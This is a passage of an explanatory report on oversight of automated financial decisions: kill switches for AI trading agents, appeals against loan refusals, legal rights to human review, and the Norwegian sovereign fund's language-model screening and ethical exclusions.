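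The committee still considers the use of agents in critical financial functions limited. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% of firms in the October survey had agents that could act within set restrictions, but those actions need not involve trading.

A kill switch that applied only to AI would be difficult to build. Regulators would have to know within seconds which orders came from AI agents, and many orders come from systems in which AI supplies only one of several forecasts. Halting all traders is simpler, and the existing market-wide pause already does that. However, only a fall in the share index triggers it, so it wouldn't respond to a collapse in bonds or currencies, or to a fault that pushed prices up.

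The Bank is using simulations to learn which features of an agent encourage herding, where many traders make the same move at once. In Project Logos, a collaboration with the Bank for International Settlements, agents based on language models act as portfolio managers in an artificial market. Simulations can reveal dangerous designs with few resources, although agents in real markets may use newer models and behave differently.

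### When many systems stop together

Agents can cause trouble together even if each one works as intended. In the Financial Markets Standards Board's corporate-bond example mentioned earlier, two dealers' agents may also react to the same signal by withdrawing from the market, which makes prices jump because hardly anyone is left to trade with.

Automatic halts can also make a fall in prices worse. Suppose ten dealers share a market equally, and a $20 million sale lowers the price by 1%. If five of them stop trading, the same sale might lower it by 2%, and if eight stop, by 5%. Each fall can trigger another dealer's loss limit. Something like this happened in the flash crash of 2010, when many firms' automated systems paused as prices moved sharply and some firms withdrew completely. Each firm had a good reason to stop, but together they left the market with too few buyers.

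Shared AI suppliers add to this risk, since one outage could stop several dealers at once.

Firms can reduce the risk by restricting trading before they halt it, for example by quoting smaller amounts at wider spreads as losses grow. They should also avoid copying the same thresholds from an industry template. No single firm can tell how many firms' automatic limits would be triggered by, say, a 3% fall in five minutes, but a regulator could check by collecting those limits in confidence.

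A pause ordered by the exchange has an advantage over separate kill switches because it stops sellers as well as buyers. When dealers withdraw one by one, those who still want to sell face a shrinking market. A pause prevents them from selling into it and gives dealers time to check their systems and return together. But it has to happen quickly. Members of the Bank of England's AI consortium warned in February that agents may shorten decision times so much that kill switches and circuit breakers can't easily keep up. A rule that waits for the whole index to fall 7% is probably too slow to be the main defence, so exchanges will have to rely mostly on the limits on each order and each share.

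## Appeals by people and firms refused capital

A lender may never discover a wrongful refusal unless the applicant appeals, whereas a trading fault shows up as a loss within seconds. In the first three years after the UK's main banks began accepting appeals from small firms in 2011, they reversed 36% of the refusals that firms contested. But only about 3% of refused firms appealed in 2012–13, so the reversal rate is weak evidence of how many uncontested refusals were wrong.

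### The steps of an appeal

A working appeal has six parts:

1. The lender gives the main reasons for the refusal and explains how to appeal.
2. The applicant can get wrong data corrected.
3. The lender accepts new information.
4. A different person, with the power to approve the loan, makes a fresh decision.
5. That person has to decide by a deadline.
6. An outside body can examine the case if the lender refuses again.

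The reasons for a refusal need to be specific enough to act on. Russel Griggs, the independent reviewer of the UK scheme, gave MPs an example in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014). A woman with a good business had moved in with her boyfriend and dropped off the voters' register, which lowered her credit score. The bank refused her a loan, and her own bank manager needed some time to find out why. Once she knew the reason, she fixed the problem and the bank lent her the money.

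Giving an applicant the wrong reason for a refusal can be worse than giving none. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6313804* describes how Barclays refused a company's application in 2025 and said the reason was "something" on a credit file. The director looked for a problem that didn't exist. Months later, the bank said the application had fallen outside its lending criteria or risk appetite.

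Correcting data can take longer than the time allowed for an appeal. Start Up Loans, according to its *Appeals Process*, gives applicants 30 days to contest a refusal after a credit check, but asks them to make sure their credit file is correct before it considers the appeal. Credit agencies can take about a month to investigate an error, so a fair process would pause the deadline during the investigation.

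Banks handle the later steps of an appeal in similar ways. According to Lloyds Bank's *Lending appeals*, a separate team reviews the file, asks for more information if necessary and aims to resolve 90% of appeals within 15 working days. A firm that wins also gets £150. Three weeks is reasonable for a five-year loan but too long for a firm that needs cash within days. In a debate published by Parallel Parliament (2014), the MP Andrew Stunell described a company that didn't appeal because its need for short-term finance would have passed before the bank answered. Lenders should have a faster track for urgent appeals.

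Lloyds doesn't accept appeals about interest rates or fees, and neither does the scheme in Ulster Bank's *How to appeal a business lending decision*. This exclusion made more sense when banks charged most customers a standard price. If a model sets each borrower's rate, the exclusion prevents borrowers from appealing one of the model's main decisions.

The outside body is the part most often missing. Barclays' *The Appeals Process FAQs* explains that the UK scheme's independent reviewer audits the banks' procedures but can't hear individual cases. The Financial Ombudsman Service did hear the Barclays complaint and ordered the bank to pay £200 for poor service, but found that the bank was entitled to refuse the loan. This kind of ombudsman checks whether a bank followed its own criteria but doesn't replace them with better ones.

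### A fresh decision or the same score again

A model that receives the same inputs normally produces the same score. Rerunning it therefore helps only when an input has changed. Take three people whom the invented lender's model refuses:

| Cause of the refusal | Rerun after checking the data | Fresh decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The file lists a debt that the applicant has repaid | Approved | Approved |
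| Income fell in June because of parental leave | Refused again | Approved, with a letter from the employer |
| The applicant can't afford the payments | Refused again | Refused, with a clear explanation |

A rerun is a sensible first step because it is quick and settles the first case. The second applicant needs a human reviewer, because the June income is correct and the model has no input for parental leave. The reviewer must be able to approve an applicant whom the model still scores above the cut-off and, as in other reviews, should record their own view before seeing the score.

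To check whether its reviewers judge appeals independently or just rerun the model, a lender can count the reversals in which no model input changed. If there are none in several hundred appeals, the reviewers are probably just rerunning the model.

Fresh decisions can earn more than they cost. If 3% of the invented lender's 4,000 refused applicants appeal each month, it gets 120 appeals. With a half-hour interview, each might cost $70, or $8,400 altogether. Suppose reviewers reverse 37% of the refusals they hear on appeal, and 8% of those borrowers default. The 44 new loans would earn an expected $360 each, or about $15,800. Appeals would still cover their cost if reviewers reversed only one in five. The earlier plan to have a person read every refusal would cost $140,000 a month, most of it spent on applicants who have nothing to add.

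### Rights to an explanation and a human decision

The law guarantees some of these steps, but few laws guarantee all of them. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Law | What brings it into play | What the applicant can get | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | In force |
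| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Automated processing in a consumer's credit assessment | An explanation and a review of the decision | Due to apply since 20 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a high-risk system's output | An explanation of the system's role | December 2027 for credit scoring |
| UK data protection law, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | In force since 5 February 2026 |
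| US credit laws | A refusal of credit | The main reasons and a way to dispute credit-file errors | In force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated technology that materially influences a decision | Notice and human review | 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |

Article 22 bars solely automated decisions with serious effects unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a firm relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

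In December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling largely prevents lenders from avoiding Article 22 by buying a score from someone else and having an employee apply it.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court said that people are entitled to a clear account of how the firm used their data to reach the result. A complex formula isn't enough, but the firm might meet the requirement by explaining how far different data would have changed the result, for example that the model would have approved an applicant with $300 less in monthly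 debt payments. If the firm claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator has to weigh the two interests.

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive is more useful to a borrower than Article 22 because it applies even when automated processing is only part of the assessment, so a lender can't remove the borrower's right by adding a token reviewer. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which people take part, but it gives borrowers only a right to an explanation. It applies to systems in the Act's high-risk category, so borrowers probably can't use it until the rules for that category take effect.

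The UK used to have a similar ban, but its *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* now permits most solely automated decisions, with tighter limits on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Firms that make these decisions must tell people about them, let people respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, calls this a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

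These UK safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision, which gives lenders a reason to describe a quick glance as a review. The regulator's draft impact assessment (ICO, 2026) reports evidence that firms apply this test inconsistently. The regulator began consulting on detailed guidance in March, and Burges Salmon, in *Automated decision-making* (2026), expected a statutory code later in the year. UK courts can consider the SCHUFA judgment but don't have to follow it.

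US law gives refused loan applicants strong rights to learn why they were refused and to correct their credit data, but almost no right to have the decision reconsidered. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and it can't simply say that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score. If the lender used a credit report, the applicant can also get a free copy and dispute errors with the bureau. Neither rule requires anyone at the lender to reconsider the loan.

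Colorado will add human review under a new law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 14 May and that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. The law covers lending, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). It replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the new law drops the earlier duty to carry out impact assessments. Human review remains as a remedy for individuals, but the assessments could have found faults affecting many people at once.

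Most of these rights belong to individuals. The EU and UK data protection rules cover a sole trader but not a company, even one with a single employee. Small companies depend mainly on schemes that banks or governments have set up for them.

### Appeals to UK banks

The UK scheme covered firms with a turnover of up to £25 million. A firm appealed to the bank that had refused it, and another lending officer there, usually a more senior one, reviewed the case.

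| Period | Appeals | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2011 to March 2012 | 2,177 | 39.5% |
| April 2012 to March 2013 | 3,311 | 39% |
| April 2013 to March 2014 | 3,518 | 32% |
| April to December 2014 | 2,810 | 21% |
| April 2016 to March 2017 | Not given | 29% |

*Leave to appeal* (Griggs, 2013) reported the first year's results, and RBS's *Bank lending returns to normal says independent appeals reviewer* (2013) reported the second year's. The next two rows come from *Small talk* (Prosser, 2014) and City A.M.'s *Banks treat small firms better as fewer loan rejections overturned*. The last row comes from Mortgage Professional America, which also reports that 31.4% of almost 19,500 appeals over six years succeeded. It describes a marked fall in the success rate since 2011, but the low figure for 2014 suggests the fall wasn't steady.

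A reversal didn't always mean the firm got the loan it asked for. Griggs counted any agreement that satisfied both sides as a reversal. RBS reported that in most of the 1,297 successful appeals in 2012–13, the final deal was very different from the original request. Some of those firms may have received a smaller loan or provided more security.

New information seems to have been the main reason appeals succeeded. In February 2014, when banks were reversing 37% of contested refusals, Griggs told Parliament that reviewers asked for extra information nine times out of ten. Griggs (2016) added in *SME remedies*, a letter to the UK's competition regulator, that very small firms often confused revenue with profit, or personal costs with business ones. Many won on appeal by supplying correct figures that they had not given at first.

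Griggs also told the committee that several banks had separately tracked the loans they approved on appeal, and that in most cases these defaulted at exactly the same rate as ordinary loans. This is encouraging, because one would expect borrowers near the cut-off to default more often. But when an MP pressed him, Griggs said it was true "in certain banks" and that others would disagree. He didn't name the banks or give their default rates.

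The comparison also can't have been very precise. By then, banks had reversed roughly 3,000 refusals. If five banks shared them equally, each had about 600 such loans, many of them recent. At a default rate of 4%, 24 of the 600 would fail, and the margin of error on that rate would be about 1.6 percentage points. A bank could therefore see no difference between the two groups even if the reversed loans were a third riskier. Changes to the terms may also have made these loans safer than the versions the banks first refused.

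Newer UK evidence mostly covers how banks explain refusals. The Lending Standards Board's *Driving Best Practice for Lenders' SME Customers* (2024) reviewed 16 lenders and found 102 failures to meet the Board's standards, only four of which concerned declined applications. That is a good result for a standard on giving clear reasons, but it doesn't show how many refusals were right.

### An outside reviewer in Ireland

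Ireland added the outside body that the UK scheme lacked. Credit Review, which the finance minister set up in 2010, examines the main banks' refusals to lend up to €3 million. According to the Irish Government's *Minister Donohoe welcomes Credit Review’s Market Commentary Report*, Credit Review had concluded 1,014 cases by the end of 2024 and upheld the appeal in 597, or 59%. Some of those 597 firms received only a promise that the bank would reconsider if they met certain targets.

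Credit Review can only recommend a loan, and a bank must follow the recommendation or explain why it won't. O'Donoghue incorrectly claims in *Bank of Ireland almost always sticks to its guns* that Credit Review can force banks to lend. Banks had followed 160 of its 167 recommendations, according to figures given to the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, in 2014.

Appeals to the banks themselves succeeded less often. O'Donoghue reports that between 2010 and 2015, Bank of Ireland upheld 130 of 761 internal appeals (17%) and AIB upheld 366 of about 1,200 (30%). More than a third of the firms that lost then went to Credit Review. If about half of those roughly 500 firms succeeded there, the outside reviewer added about 250 reversals to the banks' 496.

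The gap between the two banks may exist because Bank of Ireland made better first decisions or because its internal reviewers were more reluctant to change them. Reversals by Credit Review are a rough test, because better first decisions should have led to fewer reversals there too. By 2014 Credit Review had overturned 57% of Bank of Ireland's concluded cases and 53% of AIB's. The difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that Bank of Ireland's refusals were sounder.

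Credit Review also blames automation for some of the difficulty that firms face, because applicants now find it harder to get help from an adviser who can explain what the bank needs. Irish rules require lenders to give small firms written reasons specific to their application, as Ulster Bank tells its customers, but Credit Review found that the reasons can still be generic.

A bill described in Ibec's *Credit Review Bill 2024* (2026) would let the minister extend the service to non-bank lenders, which made about 34% of new loans to small Irish firms in 2023. By January 2026, the bill had passed the lower house and was before the upper house.

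France relies on mediation. Since 2008, a firm in dispute with its banks has been able to ask a mediator, usually a local director of the central bank, to negotiate with them. Even a high success rate would be weak evidence of whether the original refusals were justified, because a mediator seeks a deal everyone can accept and doesn't rule on who was right.

### What a reversal rate reveals about a model

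In 2012–13, UK banks refused 102,900 applications and reversed 1,297 of those refusals, or 1.3%. The 39% reversal rate covers only firms that thought they had a good enough case to appeal, so it does not show that the banks' models were wrong more than a third of the time.

Many of the refusals also involved human judgement. Griggs told the committee that banks were likely to use credit scores for loans under £25,000, while larger loans depended more on a manager's judgement. Some banks also let managers decide small loans. The published totals don't separate managers' decisions from models' decisions, so they can't show whether people or models made more mistakes.

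Even when a model did make the decision, a reversal may not mean the model was flawed. If a firm enters its revenue in the box for profit, a perfect model will still produce the wrong result, and the remedy is a better form or a phone call. A reviewer can also reverse a correct refusal out of sympathy, and the bank will find out only if the borrower defaults.

A falling reversal rate is just as hard to interpret. Griggs said banks had begun to recheck doubtful applications before refusing them, which would leave fewer mistakes for appeals to correct. But the rate would also fall if reviewers became stricter, or if more firms with weak cases heard about appeals and filed them.

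### Firms with a case that never appealed

In 2014 Griggs tested whether the scheme was missing people by sampling refusals that firms had not contested. He estimated that 2% to 5% of them should be reconsidered. The business minister told Parliament that this was not a significant problem.

It looks more serious next to the number of successful appeals. Of the 102,900 refusals in 2012–13, firms left about 99,600 uncontested. If Griggs's estimate also held for that year, between 2,000 and 5,000 of them deserved another look, compared with 1,297 successful appeals. At one bank that gave Stunell its figures, only 117 of about 50,000 refused firms won an appeal in 2013, while between 1,000 and 2,400 others may have had a case. (Stunell's own figures in the debate were ten times too high.)

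The minister spoke as if deserving another look were the same as deserving a loan. If banks had reversed only 37% of these cases, between about 700 and 1,800 successful appeals would be missing. The estimate could also be too low, because reviewers usually changed their minds over facts that weren't in the file, and an audit of the file alone will miss firms that could have won by supplying them.

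Adding Griggs's range to the known reversals suggests that between 3% and 6% of all refusals in 2012–13 were worth reconsidering. That share is far below 39%, but it still amounts to several thousand firms a year.

Many firms didn't know they could appeal. Surveys in 2013 and 2014 found that only 12% or 13% of small UK businesses had heard of the scheme, though many of the rest weren't looking for credit. In Ireland, just over half of refused firms in a 2015 survey were unaware of Credit Review, even though the two main banks had begun to mention it in their letters. A spokeswoman told O'Donoghue that many firms read only the first line of a rejection letter. The obvious fix is to state the right to appeal in that line. The problem is hard to measure elsewhere in Europe, where the European Commission (2022) found no statistics on how many refused small firms had asked their bank for feedback.

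### Appeals as a warning signal

Appeals can help a lender find a fault that affects many more people than those who appeal. Griggs described asking banks that reversed as many as 70% of contested refusals why they kept paying to make decisions twice. Two banks started gathering more information before the first decision, and their refusals fell substantially.

To find such faults, a lender needs to record the reason for each appeal and reversal, because the monthly totals vary too much to reveal them. Suppose a data supplier starts misrecording income from casual work, so the invented lender refuses 220 more people in group B each month. If 3% of them appeal, total monthly appeals rise from 120 to 127, well within the normal variation of about 11 either way.

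| Each month | Usual | With the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All appeals | 120 | 127 |
| Appeals that dispute income | 10 | 17 |
| Appeals reversed because income was wrong | 4 | 11 |

The last row is the most useful. If a lender normally reverses four refusals a month because of wrong income figures, it would reverse 11 or more in a month by chance only about once in 30 years. A lender that tracked ten such reasons would get a false alarm only about once every three years.

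The approval ratio would reveal this fault sooner than appeals would, since applicants may take a month to appeal and the lender may take several more weeks to decide. But the ratio wouldn't show the cause, while seven appeals with payslips that contradict the lender's records would lead an analyst to the data supplier.

A single reversal can justify an investigation if it reveals a fault in the system. If a reviewer finds that the lender recorded an applicant's monthly income as annual income, someone should search for every other file with the same error, as in the earlier repair of past decisions.

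As with overrides, managers shouldn't set a target for the reversal rate. Staff could meet a low target by rejecting good appeals or a high one by approving bad loans.

### When some groups appeal less

The signal works only if the people affected by a fault file appeals. Suppose members of group B appeal only 1% of refusals, perhaps because fewer of them trust the lender or have time to collect documents. The misrecorded income would then lead to about two extra appeals a month instead of seven, and the lender would probably miss the fault.

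Comparing the groups' appeals could even mislead the lender. In this example, reviewers reverse a third of the appeals from each group. The lender also interviews a random sample of refused applicants who didn't appeal, to find out how many would have won an appeal.

| Each month | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals | 3,120 | 880 |
| Appeals | 94 | 9 |
| Reversals | 31 | 3 |
| Reversals per 1,000 refusals | 10 | 3 |
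| Share of non-appellants who would have won | 4% | 8% |
| All refusals that a reviewer would reverse | 152 (5%) | 73 (8%) |

Group B has the higher rate of mistaken refusals when the lender includes people who did not appeal, although appeals alone make the model seem to treat group A about three times as badly as group B.

The sample has to be fairly large. With 200 interviews in each group, the gap between 4% and 8% could be chance, while 600 in each would make that unlikely. One reviewer could do these 1,200 interviews in about six months for $84,000. The lender would recover some of that by lending to the 72 or so people who turned out to have a case.

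Interviewing refused applicants improves on auditing their files because applicants can supply missing facts. But the interviews can't prove that the people approved as a result would repay. The lender also can't use repayment on loans approved after an appeal to judge its other refusals, because people who appeal and win are probably better risks than the other applicants it refused.

A lender can also make the two groups' appeals easier to compare by removing obstacles to appealing. It could accept appeals by phone, let applicants send a photograph of a payslip, and offer a call to anyone whose refusal depended on a single doubtful figure. If group B's appeals rise from 1% to 3% after these changes, the model hasn't become worse, and the lender should reset its baseline appeal rates before treating the increase as a warning.

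## Reviewing automated decisions to divest or exclude

A lender that reverses a wrongful refusal a week later loses little, but a fund that sells a company's shares by mistake has to buy them back at whatever price they have reached. Suppose a fund owns a $30 million stake, or 1.5% of a company worth $2 billion. If it sells within two days, it might sell for 2% below the starting price and later buy the shares back for 2% above it. The mistake would then cost $1.2 million even if the price ended where it began. If the shares had fallen 10% on a false rumour before the sale and recovered afterwards, the fund would miss a further $3 million.

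Other investors may also treat a sale as an accusation, whereas a loan refusal normally stays private. The risk is greatest for a fund as prominent as Norway's, which owns about 1.5% of all listed shares, according to RTÉ. GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles* describes the fund's ethical rules as a guide for hundreds of other investors. If some of them copy a mistaken exclusion, the fund can't undo the damage by buying back the shares it sold.

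### Financial sales and ethical exclusions

The Norwegian fund can drop a company because it looks like a bad investment or because of what it makes or does.

| | Sale on financial grounds | Ethical exclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason | Risk to the fund's returns | Products such as tobacco, or conduct such as forced labour |
| Who decides | The fund's managers | The central bank's board, usually on the advice of the Council on Ethics (suspended since November 2025) |
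| Number | 633 decisions since 2012 | 180 companies excluded at the end of 2025, 65 of them over coal |
| Reversals | 39 since 2012 | 20 from 2015 to 2025, not counting coal |

The two kinds of sale need different tests. When the fund sells its shares in a company on financial grounds, the company stays in the benchmark index, the list of shares against which the finance ministry measures the fund. The fund's performance against the index therefore shows whether the sale improved its return. This test doesn't work for exclusions because an excluded company leaves the index, as the Norwegian government explains.

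Norges Bank Investment Management, the part of the central bank that runs the fund, estimates that these sales have added 0.68 percentage points to the return on shares since 2012, or about 12 billion kroner, although they reduced the return by 0.04 points in 2025. The financial effect of a single sale can take years to judge. In 2018 the fund sold its shares in a steel producer over safety and pollution. The shares did slightly better than the market at first, but by 2025 they had fallen far enough behind that the sale had gained the fund 115 million kroner.

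The fund estimates that excluding companies for their products has lowered the benchmark's return by 3.51 percentage points since 2006, while excluding them for their conduct has raised it by 1.10. These figures can't show whether a particular exclusion was right, for example whether the company used forced labour.

The two routes overlap. Of the 58 companies the fund sold or avoided on financial grounds in 2025, 19 were exposed to markets with a high risk of human rights violations. The Norges Bank Supervisory Council, which oversees the bank, was concerned that nobody had told it how much freedom the bank apparently had to make such sales without involving the Council on Ethics. The choice of route matters to companies because the ethical route gives them a formal chance to answer, which an ordinary investment decision doesn't require.

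### How the fund screens companies

The fund's managers look for risky companies in four ways. These were the results for 2025:

| Check | Companies analysed | Sold or avoided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies about to enter the benchmark | 423 | 17 (4%) |
| Quarterly check of the benchmark and portfolio | 695 | 1 (0.1%) |
| Daily news monitoring | 200 | 18 (9%) |
| Studies of risky markets and industries | 281 | 22 (8%) |

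Language models now do some of this work. The team that monitors these risks began using Anthropic's Claude in November 2024, a spokesperson told TradeArabia. According to the fund's report, the models screen each company on its first day in the share portfolio. They scan public information, search further if a worrying theme appears, and summarise what they find. Within 24 hours they flag possible links to problems such as forced labour, corruption or fraud. The fund says its staff always review the information before making a decision.

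The fund also says it has several times sold its holding in a flagged company before other investors reacted. That is an advantage, but judging the screen would also require counting its false alarms. Because this screen runs after the purchase, the fund can act on a flag only by selling. Checking companies before they enter the benchmark is cheaper because the fund can avoid buying them.

The fund does not yet let AI make investment decisions, but DK Havenergi reports that the fund expects to eventually trust agents with some of them while people monitor the results.

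### From an allegation to an exclusion

The Council on Ethics runs its own, slower process. Before November 2025, a company accused of serious misconduct went through these steps:

1. **Detection.** Two monitoring services search the news and other sources for the Council, which also uses databases and tips from campaigners.
2. **Selection.** The Council picks cases by how serious the harm is, how closely the company is involved and whether the harm is likely to continue.
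3. **Investigation.** Its staff write to the company with questions and consult experts. They sometimes hire consultants to inspect factories and interview workers.
4. **Reply.** The company receives a draft of the recommendation and can comment on it, often at a meeting.
5. **Decision.** The central bank's board chooses between exclusion, observation, dialogue with the company and no action.
6. **Readmission.** The Council reviews excluded companies every year and recommends readmitting any for which the reason has gone.

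Few cases lead to a recommendation. The Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025* counts 395 cases involving 363 companies, handled by a staff of nine. The Council recommended excluding 17 companies. Of the 261 cases it opened that year, eight had led to a recommendation to exclude, and the Council closed 174 without making a recommendation or passing information to the bank.

Observation is the milder step and usually lasts four years. It suits cases where the company may be changing or the evidence is still unclear. Two companies were placed under observation in 2023 because their partnership with a state-owned telecoms firm in Myanmar created a risk that they were contributing to government surveillance. According to the Norwegian government, they have since separated their organisation and finances from the state firm and begun regular human rights checks.

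The Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* reports that the bank excluded 88 companies on the Council's advice in those years and put 23 under observation. In seven of the 23 cases, the Council had recommended exclusion but the bank chose the milder step. The bank ended 12 observations, two of them by excluding the company.

A fund can readmit a company because it has sold a mine or stopped making a product, so the 20 readmissions don't show how many of the original decisions were wrong. To know its error rate, a fund has to record separately how often it reverses a decision because the original facts were false.

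### The rules since November 2025

On 4 November 2025, Norway's parliament paused new ethical exclusions while a committee reviewed the rules. Under interim guidelines issued three days later, the central bank may no longer exclude companies or place them under observation, but it can still reverse earlier decisions. The Council still investigates companies using the same threshold, but it now sends the bank a risk assessment instead of a recommendation. The bank can respond by talking to the company, voting at its shareholder meetings or selling the shares as an investment decision.

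The Council doesn't publish these assessments, so outsiders can't compare its evidence with what the bank did, as they could when both recommendations and decisions were public.

The committee reported on 15 October 2026. It would restore exclusion, but normally only after the bank had tried to influence the company, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The Council would assess companies but not recommend action. The bank would decide what to do, and would still have to publish its exclusions and the reasons for them. The committee would also allow investment in nuclear-weapons makers based in allied nuclear states that have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Tveitdal's *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (2026) adds that financial considerations could sometimes outweigh ethical ones.

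Amnesty International France's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* objects that the proposals could greatly weaken independent scrutiny and reduce transparency. There is a case for letting the bank choose the response, since it talks to companies regularly and knows what a sale would cost. But the bank, as the investor, would then decide whether to sell its own profitable holding, and published reasons are the main protection against a self-serving decision.

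These proposals are not yet law. The prime minister explained in *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) that they will go to a public hearing, after which the government will make its own proposal. The interim guidelines apply until parliament decides.

### Why most flags are wrong

As with the lender's alarms, most flags from even an accurate screen are false when true cases are rare. Suppose 1% of 8,000 companies are seriously involved in abuses, and a screen catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

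| | True cases | Other companies | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 72 | 396 | 468 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 7,524 | 7,532 |
| Total | 80 | 7,920 | 8,000 |

Only 72 of the 468 flags, or 15%, are correct. A fund that divested from every flagged company would make more than five mistaken sales for each justified one. If only one company in 1,000 were a true case, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct.

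Requiring two screens to flag the same case would help if their errors were unrelated. The requirement would then leave 65 true cases and 20 false ones flagged, but it would miss 15 true cases instead of eight. However, two language models that process the same false news story will probably make the same mistake. The Council warns that AI makes information easier to gather but may make it easier to manipulate, so checking the original source matters more than before.

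A nine-person staff could review 468 flags. That is 52 per person, compared with the 44 cases per person that the Council handled in 2025. Finding the eight missed companies is harder, because a random sample of 400 unflagged companies has only about a 35% chance of including any of them.

It is better to look where abuses are likely and news coverage is sparse. More than half of the fund's companies are in Asia, many of them small, and the Council finds that monitoring services struggle to cover emerging markets. The Council therefore also investigates whole industries. In 2025 it began examining every shoe manufacturer the fund owned in certain high-risk countries, whether or not anyone had accused them. The first few inspections found nothing serious enough to justify exclusion.

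Appearing on somebody else's list isn't enough to justify exclusion either. Campaign groups and the UN publish lists of companies linked to Israeli settlements in the West Bank. The Council uses these lists but has not recommended excluding every company on them. Some lists include companies whose links have ended, but the fund's rules require a close and continuing connection. In some cases the Council couldn't verify that a company did the business described.

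### How far sustainability ratings disagree

Many funds screen companies using environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings they buy. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ratings from six major providers. The correlation between two providers' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Credit ratings from different agencies have correlations above 0.9.

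If two providers rate the same 1,000 companies, and their ratings follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.54, only about 35 companies will be in the worst 100 for both. A fund that excludes the worst tenth would therefore replace nearly two-thirds of its exclusion list by switching providers.

The researchers sorted the providers' indicators into common categories and traced the disagreement to three causes:

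- **Measurement (56%).** Providers measure the same thing differently. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits.
- **Scope (38%).** One provider counts something, such as lobbying, that another ignores.
- **Weight (6%).** Providers give the same category different importance.

They also found that a provider's overall opinion of a company seems to influence the company's scores in individual categories, so several bad scores from one provider may not be independent evidence. The ratings date from 2014 and the providers have changed their methods since, so the exact figures may be different now. Still, a reviewer who receives a low rating should ask which fact produced it. Averaging several ratings hides that fact and mixes different ideas of what a good company is.

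### How companies can contest a rating or exclusion

The EU's regulation on ESG ratings has applied since 2 July 2026. Before issuing a company's first rating, a provider must give the company at least two full working days to point out factual errors. The provider must also have a complaints procedure that lets rated companies challenge its data or how it applied its method, and people who weren't involved in the rating must investigate complaints. Existing providers can keep operating while they seek authorisation from ESMA, so some are probably still waiting for a decision.

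These rights help a company correct a factual error, such as being linked to a factory that belongs to another company with a similar name. They help much less when the company disagrees with what a rating covers or how the provider measures it, for example by counting lawsuits instead of staff turnover. ESMA supervises how providers work but may not interfere with the content of a rating, so a company can't ask it for a better score. The regulation also excludes ratings that a financial firm produces only for its own use, so a fund's internal language model can flag a company without the company ever learning of it.

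Under the Norwegian fund's old exclusion rules, a company had a stronger right than a refused borrower, who usually has to appeal after the decision. The company could answer the actual case against it beforehand. A good answer seems to need more than written policies. The Council has found that these often don't match conditions in practice, so it asks for risk assessments, whistleblowing reports and evidence that the company has carried out its plans. After exclusion, the company's best route is to show at the yearly review that the harmful activity has stopped.

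### Delay, staged selling and a second approver

How long a fund should wait before a financial sale depends on how fast it can investigate. In the earlier example of the $30 million stake, suppose a true allegation has a 5% chance of becoming public in any week and would then cut the stake's value by 30%, or $9 million. A one-week investigation has an expected cost of $450,000 if the flag is true, while selling at once wastes $1.2 million if it is false. The fund should therefore sell immediately only if it is at least 73% sure the flag is true. Flags from the screen above are right only 15% of the time, so the fund should investigate first.

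If the investigation takes six months instead, the news has about a 74% chance of getting out before it ends, and the threshold for selling falls to 15%. If the fund has only a flag as evidence, it would then do about equally well by selling everything or waiting.

Staged selling is better than either. If a smaller sale moves the price proportionally less, selling a third of the stake and buying it back costs about $130,000 instead of $1.2 million. The fund avoids a third of the loss if the flag is true, so the partial sale is worth more than $200,000 on average. It can sell the rest if the investigation confirms the problem. This assumes the news isn't public yet. Once the price has fallen, selling quickly saves much less and starts to resemble a stop-loss rule.

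A fund that excludes a company for its conduct isn't trying to sell before other investors do, so it can stop buying more shares, investigate, and wait for the company's reply before it decides. If it excludes the company, it should finish selling before it announces the decision, because the announcement may lower the share price.

A second approver reduces mistakes further. Suppose each reviewer confirms 90% of true flags and wrongly confirms 10% of false ones:

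| | Justified sales | Mistaken sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 65 | 40 |
| Two reviewers who must agree | 58 | 4 |

The second reviewer prevents 36 mistaken sales but blocks about seven justified ones. For decisions to sell, that benefit usually outweighs the harm, and the fund can keep monitoring the companies whose shares it keeps. The result depends on the second reviewer forming a view before seeing the first reviewer's conclusion.

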